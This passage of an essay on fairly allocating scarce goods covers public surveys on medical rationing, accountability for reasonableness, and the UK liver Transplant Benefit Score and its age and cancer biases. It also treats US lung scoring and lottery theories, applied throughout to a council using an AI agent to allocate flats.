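Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland, including general practitioners, medical students and other health professionals, about ten allocation principles. They asked about nine of them for each of three imagined shortages: 100 kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people in a flu epidemic, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people.

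For the kidneys, 83.8% of lay people thought it fair to treat the sickest first and 69.5% thought a waiting list fair. Among the general practitioners, 79.7% thought it fair to allocate by prognosis, 74.5% by treating the sickest first, and 72.6% by a combination of age, prognosis and chance. The general practitioners' views varied with the resource, whereas lay people answered in much the same way for all three shortages. For hip replacements, the general practitioners' support for treating the sickest first rose to 84.0% and their support for prognosis fell to 63.7%. Both groups thought it unfair to draw lots, to reward past service to the community or to favour patients who paid towards their treatment.

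Respondents who placed themselves further to the political right were more likely to approve of favouring patients who paid. For kidneys and hips, they were also more likely to approve of favouring patients who hadn't caused their own condition. If a council asks a small panel to approve its criteria, the answer may therefore depend on who is on the panel.

The public's two favourite principles are the two that Persad and colleagues reject, but the survey's wording may exaggerate the conflict. Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, points out that the survey described the sickest patients as those who need the organ "most urgently". This wording makes need part of the definition and may have made the principle more attractive. Krütli and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition differed from the ethicists'.

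The Swiss survey also didn't offer saving the most lives as an option. In *Preferences for scarce medical resource allocation* (2020), 515 people ranked eight principles, including that one. They strongly preferred saving the most lives and treating the sickest first, and ranked lotteries and reciprocity last. In another survey, *Consensual ideas for prioritizing patients* (2022), 500 adults most often favoured saving the most lives, followed by treating the sickest first and then the youngest first. But saving the most lives can conflict with treating the sickest first, because the sickest patients are often the least likely to survive even with treatment, and a ranking of principles doesn't show what people would do in those cases.

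People may also endorse a principle but hesitate over what follows from it. In *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation*, Buhr, Huynh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,545 people, mostly in California, about rules for rationing life support during the pandemic. On a scale from 1 to 10, lay people rated the aim of saving the most lives 9.04 on average. They gave only 5.40, about the middle of the scale, to taking life support from a patient who was less likely to survive and giving it to someone with better chances. Emanuel and colleagues had recommended this as a way to save more lives. Health professionals were somewhat more willing, averaging 6.41. The respondents were far from typical, since 86% had a university degree, but the gap between lay people's two ratings is a reason to show people which households would lose under a criterion before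 asking them to approve it.

Support for social usefulness as a criterion is mixed. *Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2020) found across eight experiments with 2,310 participants that people generally dismissed rules that would save doctors before unemployed people. Only 44.3% of the Swiss general practitioners thought it fair to favour essential workers for hospital beds in an epidemic. But Buhr and colleagues' respondents supported some priority for front-line health workers, as well as for women in late pregnancy. A council that wants to reserve flats for nurses should expect to have to explain why it chose nurses.

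Average ratings can also hide a split. *Polarized citizen preferences for the ethical allocation of scarce medical resources* reports that citizens in 20 countries tended to want either no triage (a random draw or a queue) or extensive triage using all the common criteria. Prognosis was the least controversial criterion. If housing applicants are split in the same way, a compromise that gives a little weight to a few criteria might satisfy neither side.

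### When public opinion should count

Persad, who co-wrote the 2009 review, doesn't think surveys can show which criteria are right. If the majority view were right by definition, a society could never make a moral mistake. When slavery was legal in the United States, many people would presumably have said that slaves should not receive scarce medicine, and they would have been wrong. Survey respondents also don't treat fairness as a matter of majority opinion. When they consider whether a waiting list is fair, they think about waiting lists rather than what other respondents will say.

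Surveying experts doesn't solve the problem. Transplant doctors know better than the public which drugs prevent organ rejection, but Persad doubts they have special expertise in whose life should come first. Their training encourages them to think about the patient in front of them. Similarly, a housing officer knows what damp does to a building but may have no special insight into whether damp should outrank two years of waiting.

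Persad still thinks public opinion can help people work out what is right. It shows which questions are in dispute, and a criterion's unpopularity can be a reason to re-examine the argument for it. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, which Persad cites, a large group is very likely to reach the right answer by majority vote if each person judges independently and is right more often than not. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Persad also notes that voters often influence one another, so their judgments aren't independent. The theorem therefore gives only weak support to a popular criterion unless there is some reason to think people judge such questions well.

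The reasons people give can be more useful than their votes. If the mother's supporters say waiting time matters because waiting is itself a hardship, the council can check whether people on its list suffer more the longer they wait.

Public opinion has a larger role in putting criteria into practice, though philosophers disagree about how large. John Rawls held that a policy cannot be just if only superhumanly altruistic people could live under it, so evidence about what people will tolerate helps determine what justice requires. G. A. Cohen held that such evidence is relevant only to what a society can achieve, and that a fair rule is still fair if nobody will follow it. Rawls also argued that officials must justify decisions about basic justice with reasons that others can reasonably be expected to accept. Officials who follow this view have to respond to a popular and reasonable alternative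 even when they think their own criterion is better. Others think officials should simply do what is right.

Allocation criteria can also provoke a backlash. Excluding patients with a very poor prognosis from transplants might be the best policy in theory, but their families' anger could make the whole system less effective. A second-best rule may then be the only one that works. Persad warns against taking this reasoning too far, since a rule that is easy to introduce may be too unfair to be worth introducing.

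Persad accepts that reasonable people could adopt various systems, including one with a queue if its designers could prevent serious unfairness, but rejects allocation by race, religion or national origin, however popular. The council could therefore reasonably let the public vote on whether to use damp or waiting time as the criterion, but a large majority for putting native-born applicants first would not make that rule fair.

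### Accountability for reasonableness

If several criteria are defensible, somebody still has to choose between them. Norman Daniels and James Sabin addressed this problem in a 1997 article on American health insurers. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* describes the article's origins and main ideas. People who will never agree on principles might still agree on a fair way to choose. Daniels and Sabin called their approach "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions. The second column of the table below follows the definitions in *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*.

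| Condition | What it requires | What the housing council would do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting different needs with limited resources | Defend each criterion by how it helps to house people, which would exclude favours for party donors |
| Publicity | Public access to decisions and the reasons for them | Publish the criteria the agent applies and why the council chose them |
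| Appeals and revision | A way to challenge decisions and revise them in the light of new evidence or arguments | Let households argue that a criterion is wrong, as well as that the agent misread their file |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation of the process | Have a regulator check that the council meets the other conditions |

Under this approach, as in Rawls's view of legitimacy, a decision can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a fair trial, whose verdict people can accept even if they think the jury got it wrong.

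Critics doubt that procedure can avoid the original disagreement. *The ethical canary* explains that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, and that the relevance condition brings back the moral questions the procedure was meant to avoid. Suppose long-standing residents want the council to count years lived in the city. They consider this obviously relevant, while recent arrivals consider it a polite way to exclude them. The condition requires the council to use reasons that fair-minded people would accept, but each side thinks it is being fair-minded. Some critics also object that the approach disregards religious reasons.

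A defender can reply that the conditions are useful even if they don't end disagreement, because they require the council to give the newcomers a reason that doesn't depend on already being a long-standing resident. That rules out "People who have lived here longest deserve more", but it might allow "People with children at a local school would lose more by moving away". The newcomers could then ask the council to count their own children's schools too. This reply is good where the aim is to remove indefensible criteria. It is weaker for the choice between damp and waiting time, since both are clearly relevant and the conditions don't rank them, so the council still has to vote. Persad and colleagues similarly argue in the 2009 review that legitimacy requires a fair procedure, but that a fair procedure cannot guarantee a just allocation.

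Meeting the relevance condition also depends on who takes part. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a strategy for managing hospital waiting times in Ontario. The strategy's expert panels tried to use scientific evidence and other justifiable factors, but the public took no part in any of the decisions. The study found the condition only partly met, because nobody could know whether the public would have chosen the same reasons or applied them the same way.

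Lay people in the survey by Buhr and colleagues wanted patients to help develop rationing policies (7.10 out of 10) and hospitals to make the policies public (8.42). Health professionals agreed slightly less strongly with both. Some respondents worried that publication would help privileged patients choose a hospital whose rules favoured them. Publishing housing criteria could similarly favour the best-informed applicants, who would learn which details to emphasise. However, if the criteria were secret, losing households could not dispute them, and the council can reduce the advantage by asking everyone for the same details.

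The Swedish experiments on procedure suggest that helping to choose the criteria won't make refused households much happier. The better argument for involving them is that they know things the council doesn't, and that people who live under a rule that can leave a family without a home should have a say in it.

### Learning criteria from people's judgements

Some researchers have tried to build the views of affected people into an algorithm. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) discusses several such projects. In a study of kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, Freedman and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the WeBuildAI project, Lee and colleagues asked the people involved in a food-donation service how its algorithm should balance equity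 against efficiency when distributing donations.

The usual method is to show people many pairs of claimants and fit a model to their choices. The model gives each claimant a score, normally by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, the probability that people prefer claimant A to claimant B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. If the couple with the asthmatic son scores one point more than the mother, the predicted probability that people choose the couple is about 73%. The computer adjusts the weights until these predictions fit the choices people made. If several people take part, the designers then have to combine their preferences into one rule.

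This method appeals to councils because people often find it easier to choose between two families than to say how many months of waiting equal a damp bedroom. But it assumes that people have stable preferences and that a simple formula can represent them. Keswani and colleagues tested these assumptions by interviewing 20 members of the American public in 2024. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features of patients should count, chose between the two patients in each of three pairs, and explained their reasons.

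Many of the reasons didn't fit a weighted sum. Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise didn't give every unit of a feature the same weight. One counted whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. A weighted sum has to add the same amount for the second child as for the first. Others counted dependants only if the children were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another. Some ignored small differences. One participant disregarded a two-year gap on the waiting list because a five-year gap in life expectancy seemed to matter more.

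People also gave the same feature different meanings. Some valued time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others because they thought those who had waited longest should go first. These reasons may produce the same choices in most comparisons and the same weight in a model, so a council that knows only the weight can't tell which reason its residents had. Yet the reasons lead to different answers for the mother in the dry but cramped room. Her two years of waiting should count for less than two years in a damp flat if waiting time stands for hardship, but in full if it stands for a place in the queue.

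Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Another chose a patient whose ten extra years might let a child grow up with a parent, and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In the data used to train a model, this choice would look the same as one made without doubt.

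The study is limited evidence against such models. Two of the three comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose them because people in earlier work had often changed their answers to them. Easier cases would probably have produced more stable judgements. The interviews also show how people reason, but not how often a weighted sum would choose a different patient than they would. A crude formula may predict decisions well even when it misdescribes the thinking behind them.

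To losing claimants, however, the residents' reasoning matters as well as how accurately a model predicts their choices. A council that says "residents chose these weights" needs to be able to say why, or it can't meet the relevance condition. Keswani and colleagues favour models fitted to each individual, which could work for a personal assistant but not for ten flats that need one common rule. Their finding that people revise their views as they explain them suggests a different use for the paired comparisons. Residents could discuss the cases they disagree on, such as the mother and the couple, and then vote on a written rule after seeing it applied to both.

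## Turning criteria into a score: lessons from organ allocation

Suppose the council ends the argument over damp and waiting time by voting that each flat should go to the household that will benefit most. Before the agent can rank forty households on that principle, someone has to decide which records to use to measure benefit and how many years of it to count. These details can determine who gets a flat, yet residents who argued for weeks about the principle may never hear about them.

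The UK's system for allocating donated livers is well documented. Its algorithm is a set of regression formulas that predict survival from medical measurements, so it is much simpler than a language model. But like the housing agent, it ranks everyone with a claim and selects one.

### From "most benefit" to a number

Until 2018, UK transplant centres mostly received livers from their own area, and each centre usually chose its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, then replaced this system with a national one. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, its presentation for hospital staff, explains that most livers from donors who died of brain death now go first to the patient on a national list with the highest Transplant Benefit Score for that liver.

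The score compares two predictions. One model estimates how likely the patient is to be alive at each point over the next five years without a transplant. A second estimates the same thing if the patient receives this particular liver. Each model produces a falling curve, and the area under the curve is the number of days the patient can expect to live within the five years. The score is the difference:

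*Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant*

At launch the models used 21 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and the cause of the liver disease, and seven about the donor. A patient's score depends partly on the donor, so it changes from one liver to the next. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, lists 16 facts about the patient, still including age, and six about the donor. Under this policy, staff calculate scores to five decimal places before treating two patients as tied. Scores are in days, so the fifth decimal place represents less than one second of predicted life.

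The aim was to give each liver to the person who would gain the most life from it. That aim doesn't imply a five-year limit, which came from the available data. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

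### How the five-year limit favours older patients

Two hypothetical patients could receive the same liver. A man of 65 would live one more year without a transplant and 12 years with it. A woman of 30 would live three more years without a transplant and 35 years with it. The table shows how much each gains if the formula stops counting after a certain number of years.

| Years counted | The man's gain | The woman's gain | Who gets the liver |
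|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | The man |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | The man |
| 14 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 14 − 3 = 11 | Tie |
| 20 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 | The woman |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 | 35 − 3 = 32 | The woman |

With a new liver, both patients would outlive the five-year limit, so the formula credits each with the same five years and the only remaining difference is how soon they would die without one. A score meant to measure benefit ends up measuring need. Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order, and the woman moves ahead only when the limit passes 14 years. (Real predictions are probabilities, and some older recipients die within ten years, so a longer limit would help younger patients more gradually than this.)

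It may still be right to treat the man first, because she has three years in which another liver could arrive. But Persad and colleagues' objection to sickest-first allocation applies here too. If patients like him keep joining the list, she could lose every time until she is as close to death as they are.

Even becoming that ill may not be enough for a younger patient. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. A modelling study by Attia and colleagues found that older patients who weren't yet ill enough to qualify for the list could outscore many younger patients with very urgent disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a statement that six other patient groups signed, quotes the study. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis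 (PSC), a chronic disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.

The study used records from 1,808 patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had the same median severity on the usual blood-test scale as those aged 25 to 49. But the median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger one. With a transplant, it was 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger one. Nearly all of the older group's advantage therefore came from the prediction of survival without a transplant.

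Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the first prediction is right. If older people with the same blood results do die much sooner without a transplant, the score correctly reflects their greater danger, although it still ignores the decades a younger patient could gain. But Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. If so, some younger patients are losing out to people in no greater danger.

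According to press reports, younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. This gap is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because people who can survive longer without a transplant tend to wait longer under any system that puts the sickest first. The Edinburgh comparison is stronger evidence because the two groups were equally ill on the usual scale.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned in its response to an official consultation that the limit underestimated younger patients' gain in years of life. The limit stayed. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers didn't mention the effect on younger patients even in a 2024 paper that discussed the five-year limit among the algorithm's weaknesses.

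### When cancer appeared to help people survive

The age effect follows from what the designers chose to predict, but patients with liver cancer lost out because of an error in the prediction itself. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues showed that the algorithm predicted longer survival without a transplant for these patients than for otherwise identical patients without cancer. It therefore gave the cancer patients lower scores, and they rarely received livers through the scheme for most of its first three years.

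Narayanan and colleagues suggest how this could have happened. The developers had fitted separate formulas to patients with and without cancer, and the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways. Each formula could look sensible on its own, so the absurd result appeared only when someone changed a single patient's diagnosis and compared the two results.

A reader commented that their essay was too harsh and cited a reply in *The Lancet*. According to the reader, Raj and colleagues argued there that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not a formula in which cancer itself adds to predicted survival. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the estimates in October 2022.

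### NHS Blood and Transplant's defence

The main argument for the scheme is that fewer people died while waiting. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared national records from before and after the change. NHS Blood and Transplant's own statisticians led the paper. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer after joining it, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Allen and colleagues conclude that the scheme met its objectives, and that monitoring continues so that staff can investigate signs that some patients are losing out.

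The later record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that under the scheme, between 6% and 12% of each year's new patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The years under the scheme include the pandemic, when some centres closed temporarily, so neither the better nor the worse years show how well the score was working.

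A simulation run before the launch is more informative, because it applied different rules to the same patients and livers. It included 629 donors and 1,287 people who joined the list in 2013.

| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill | Total years lived by all patients |
|---|---|---|
| The system then in use | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need (shortest predicted survival without a transplant) | 48 | 5,187 |
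| Utility (longest predicted survival after a transplant) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit (the difference between the two) | 48 | 5,262 |

NHS Blood and Transplant told hospital staff that the new scheme could save 45 more lives a year (93 minus 48). Ranking by need alone would have saved the same number. The benefit calculation added 75 years of life across all 1,287 patients, or about three weeks each. That is a small gain for a formula that doctors and patients found much harder to understand. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the actual fall in deaths came from measuring need better, moving to a national list, or both.

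The defence still has merit. The forty-five people saved in the simulation would also have been patients with families, and a refused patient could reasonably prefer a system with far fewer deaths to one that treated her own age group better. But the evidence supports replacing the old system more than it supports this particular score, and a younger patient can object to the five-year limit without wanting the old system back.

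### What a patient on the list could find out

When the scheme began, PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told patients already on the list to expect a letter explaining it. Narayanan and colleagues retell the story, from the *Financial Times* investigation, of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors didn't know the basics of how the algorithm worked. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it.

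She eventually found a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and colleagues. With it she could see how the algorithm scored someone like her. A patient can do this without following the regression formulas, since she mainly wants to know how they treat one case. The public list of characteristics would have helped her much less. It showed that age counted but not how, and a reader could easily have guessed that being young was an advantage.

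She also learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal it. A national panel considers people whom the normal criteria keep off the list, but it didn't let patients already on the list challenge their ranking. Under the current policy, a centre can turn down a liver offered to a named patient but can't accept it for another patient who its doctors think needs it more.

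Patients could also be wrong about their chances in other ways. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that waiting time doesn't count for most people on the list, because research suggests that counting it wouldn't improve need, utility or benefit. Someone entering a third year on the list might assume she was nearing the front. Her position also depends on her hospital keeping her records current, since the score uses the latest test results the hospital has sent in, which it has to update every three months.

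The score doesn't determine who gets every liver, either. In the scheme's first ninety months, patients selected by score received 2,389 livers, a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors. Very urgent cases and children came first, and livers from donors whose hearts had stopped went to local centres, where doctors chose the recipient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls these locally allocated livers a "lifeline" for some of its patients, because doctors could use them to help people whom the score disadvantaged. Some people who lost out under the score preferred doctors' discretion, even though it was less transparent than the algorithm.

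### The 2025 review

In spring 2025 a committee reviewing the scheme asked patients for their views. PSC Support and the six groups that signed its statement wanted independent experts to review the calculation, and wanted the score to give more weight to years of life beyond the limit. They also objected that the score, which counts days alive as a success, took no account of how patients lived while they waited. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing."

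PSC Support's *NLOS* announcement shows that NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations to charities and the public on 23 September. According to the charity's response six days later, the draft proposed:

- ranking patients by need, with quality of life and more clinical factors added to the usual blood-test scale;
- no longer using age as an unadjusted variable;
- extra points for patients with certain diagnoses;
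- a simpler design, with a tool for calculating scores;
- an appeals process for patients who dispute their priority.

The draft moved away from benefit and back towards need, which fits the simulation's finding that ranking by benefit prevented no more deaths. It also addressed several of Meredith's complaints. But adding quality of life will raise the original difficulty again. PSC Support agrees with the committee that nobody has yet validated a good way to measure it for this purpose. Whoever designs the new score will have to use whatever questionnaire or hospital record is available, and patients whose suffering it misses may be the next group that a score unintentionally disadvantages.

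The change has been slow. Manas (2025) reported in December, in *Medical Director Bulletin*, that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written the *Lancet* letter about the cancer error, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it. But in July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as its method for matching livers to patients. PSC Support had already complained that some adjustments agreed under the old scheme were still outstanding after more than five years. A council that finds a fault in its housing agent may be able to correct the model in an afternoon, but the committee that has to approve the correction could still take years.

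The supply of donor livers may increase before a new allocation formula is introduced. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* (2026) describes a technique for getting more usable livers from donors, which the UK's governments have funded since April 2026. Fewer patients would then miss out on a transplant, but the way they are ranked would not change.

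### Published weights and skipped patients in the United States

American patients can see more of how their scores work. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees organ transplants, includes a user guide to the calculators for liver patients' urgency scores in its *Current policy & guidance*. The policy generally gives priority to the most urgent patients within a certain distance of the donor's hospital.

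The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) describes an older US system for allocating lungs, based on urgency, survival benefit, waiting time and distance. In March 2023 the national transplant network replaced it with a composite score out of 100 and published how many points each part could contribute. These were the maximum points at launch.

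| Part of the lung score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Chance of surviving for five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height or antibodies that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Short distance and ease of transport | 10 |
| Having donated an organ in the past | 5 |

Here somebody chose the weight for youth, so a 60-year-old who loses to a teenager can see the 20 points, ask why it isn't 10, and find out who voted for it. The British score also treats people of different ages differently, but nobody set a number for how much age should matter. The effect of age came from the survival data and the five-year limit, so Meredith had no such decision to dispute.

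Publishing the weights didn't prevent mistakes. Within months, patients with blood type O were receiving fewer lungs than before, and the network changed the points for blood type in September 2023. That was much faster than the four years it took to deal with the British score's treatment of cancer patients, perhaps partly because blood type had its own line in the formula, which the network could adjust without refitting a survival model.

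A published formula also helps only if people follow the list it produces. In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the organisations that distribute organs had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. They can have a good reason to do this, because an organ survives only a few hours outside the body. If one hospital after another turns it down, offering it to a centre that will certainly take it may keep it from being wasted. But who loses out then depends on somebody's judgement about speed rather than on the list.

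Patients may also miss out on an organ even when the order is followed, because their own hospital declines it for them. In PBS's *Panel urges changes to make US organ transplants more fair*, Kenneth Kizer, who led the National Academies' panel, said that patients too often never hear about this. Neither kind of loss comes with a refusal letter, so a patient could know every weight in the formula, calculate her score correctly, and still not know that an organ she was next in line for had gone to someone else.

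## When to draw lots instead of ranking

An agent that scores claimants can nearly always put one ahead of another by calculating more decimal places. Staff in the UK's liver scheme compare scores to the fifth decimal place before they treat two patients as tied. If a council used a gap that small to decide who got its last flat, the refused household could check the arithmetic, find it correct and still feel that it had lost for no reason. The council could instead admit that the agent can't tell the two claims apart, and draw lots.

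Most respondents in the surveys of allocation principles disliked lotteries, although Emanuel and colleagues recommended them for patients with similar prognoses. Philosophers have defended lotteries for several reasons, and which reason the council accepts affects what sort of lottery it should run.

### What a chance is worth to a household that loses

Brighton and Hove council in England caused an outcry when it decided to let schools allocate places by lottery. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends the idea by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose two children have equal claims to one place. They can't share it, and leaving it empty would waste it. The school could choose by ability, but if ability is relevant, the claims weren't equal, and if it isn't, the school has no good reason to use it. An auction would favour the child with richer parents. That leaves a lottery.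 A child could reasonably object to getting a smaller chance than an equal rival, but Saunders thinks neither could reasonably object to equal chances.

Some simple rules resemble lotteries. Saunders accepts these "natural lotteries" as long as nobody can predict whom they will favour. Distance from the school fails this test because parents who can afford it buy houses near good schools. A housing queue can fail for a similar reason.

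The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and that a chance of getting a good itself partly satisfies a claim to it. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only equal result is that neither gets it. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes a passage describing that result as perfectly fair, but it would waste the kidney. A coin toss instead gives each patient an equal chance, as a "surrogate" for the equal shares that neither can have.

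The main objection, which gives Wasserman's (1996) *Let them Eat Chances* its title, is that a chance is no substitute for the good itself. A 20% chance of a flat doesn't house a family sleeping in a relative's living room, and if the family loses the draw, it no longer has even the chance. Lazenby (2014) explains in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* that Wasserman thinks a lottery can express respect for people's equal status but adds nothing to fairness. The political theorist Peter Stone also rejects Broome's view. According to *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of Stone's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that if chances made up for missing out on a kidney, the losers ought to receive larger chances than the winner. But nobody can give larger chances only to the people who are going to lose.

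This defeats the idea that having had a chance compensates the losers. Broome needs only the weaker premise that two people with equal claims are treated more equally if both had a chance than if only one did.

Lazenby, who agrees with Broome that a chance counts for something, offers a test. Suppose the council can offer a chance to only one of two households, one that has already lost a draw and one that has never been in one. If a past chance counts for something, the household that has never had one should get it. If a draw only expresses respect, the earlier draw gives no reason to favour either household. Lazenby finds the first answer more plausible.

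A waiting list makes that answer harder to accept. On chances alone, a family that had lost five draws would have a weaker claim to a place in the sixth than a family that joined last week. The council would probably want to favour the family that keeps losing. It could count that family's extra months of hardship, but these would have to outweigh the five chances the family had already received. It seems more likely that a chance is worth having before a draw and worth very little afterwards.

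Many households would also lose repeatedly. A household with a 20% chance in each round has about a one-in-three chance of losing five rounds in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The review of Stone's book argues that even if every draw is fair, being disadvantaged by sheer bad luck is still an injustice. A refused household could therefore agree that the council was right to draw lots and still think its lack of a home is unfair.

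### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone argues that a lottery has a "sanitizing effect", because it prevents bad reasons from influencing who wins. It also excludes good reasons, so he recommends lotteries when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones. His argument holds even if a chance of winning has no value to the people who lose.

The case for drawing lots between close scores is stronger when an AI agent does the scoring. Suppose the agent takes half a point off applications with foreign names. That makes no difference when one household scores 80 and another 60, but between households with nearly equal claims it can decide the outcome, always against the same people. If the council drew lots whenever two scores were within two points of each other, most of those households would get an even chance.

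A household that the agent wrongly places ten points down never enters the draw, so the draw can't help it. Stone's argument therefore supports checking how the agent decides who is eligible at least as much as it supports the lottery.

### Do lots waste the good?

The most radical defence of equal chances is John Taurek's 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?" Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either five people or one person who needs all of it, and suggested tossing a coin. He argued that each of the six stands to lose only their own life, so nobody suffers the loss of five. He thought equal chances would best express equal concern for each person. Philosophers usually take him to require that everyone get an equal chance of rescue, though Lang and Lawlor argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (2016) that his position was weaker.

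The obvious objection to tossing a coin between saving one person and saving five is that it may let four more people die than necessary. Broome (1998), a leading defender of lotteries, accepts in *Kamm on fairness* that a coin toss is the only fair procedure in such a case, but he would still save the five because he thinks the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

The three households competing for the last flat raise a milder version of the problem. Assume that all ten people in these households have equally strong claims to a decent home, and that the flat would fit any of the three.

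| Rule | Mother and daughter | Couple and son | Family of five | People housed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one household | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3 |
| Draw one person and house the whole family | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Choose the largest household | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 |

Drawing lots by household follows Taurek by giving every person the same chance, but it houses fewer people on average. Drawing lots by person seems like a compromise, though the mother could complain that her daughter's chance is now less than half that of a child in the larger family.

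How much a lottery can waste depends on who is in it. If the council draws lots among all forty households, a flat may go to the one that needs it least. If it draws lots only among households within two points of the highest score, the winner's score is at most two points below the highest. Waste is therefore a serious objection to replacing a ranking with a lottery, but a fairly weak objection to using one to settle close cases.

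### Equal, tie-break and weighted lotteries

In an equal lottery, every household that qualifies has the same chance. With ten flats and forty households, that is 25%.

In a tie-break lottery, the agent ranks the households first, and the council draws lots only among those the ranking can't separate. Suppose there are ten flats, and six households are clearly ahead, nine are too close to separate, and 25 are clearly behind. The six get flats without a draw, and the nine draw lots for the remaining four, with a 44% chance each. The other 25 have no chance, so the lottery gives them no extra reason to accept their refusal.

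A weighted lottery gives people with stronger claims a larger chance. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) sets out Broome's version, in which each claimant's relative chance equals the relative strength of their claim. If a council has one flat and five households whose claims have weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, it can give each household as many tickets as its claim's weight and draw one of the ten.

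| Household | Weight | Tickets | Chance of the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 2 | 4, 5 | 20% |
| C | 2 | 6, 7 | 20% |
| D | 2 | 8, 9 | 20% |
| E | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Household E has the weakest claim but still has a real chance, which it would never get from a ranking. However, household A, with the strongest claim, loses seven times out of ten. If the weights measure how much each household would benefit, the average benefit is the sum of each weight multiplied by its chance: 0.3 × 3 + 3 × (0.2 × 2) + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2. Giving the flat to household A would produce 3, and an equal lottery would produce 2 on average, so in this example the weighted lottery loses nearly as much benefit as an equal one.

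Whether household A can complain depends on whether Broome or Lazenby is right. Broome weighs the fairness of giving everyone a chance against the fairness of the result, so a lottery can justify giving the flat to household E. For Lazenby, the fairness of the result always comes first, and chances count only when the possible results are equally fair. On Lazenby's view, the council should give household A the flat and draw lots only if another household's claim is equally strong.

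A weighted lottery also becomes less proportional when there is more than one flat. Suppose the council has two flats for these five households, draws one winner, removes that household's tickets and draws again. Household A's chance of getting a flat rises to 56%, B, C and D each have 41%, and E has 22%. Household A's claim is still three times as strong as E's, but its chance is only about two and a half times as large. A council that promises chances "in proportion to need" should publish the actual percentages.

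### Who sets the weights

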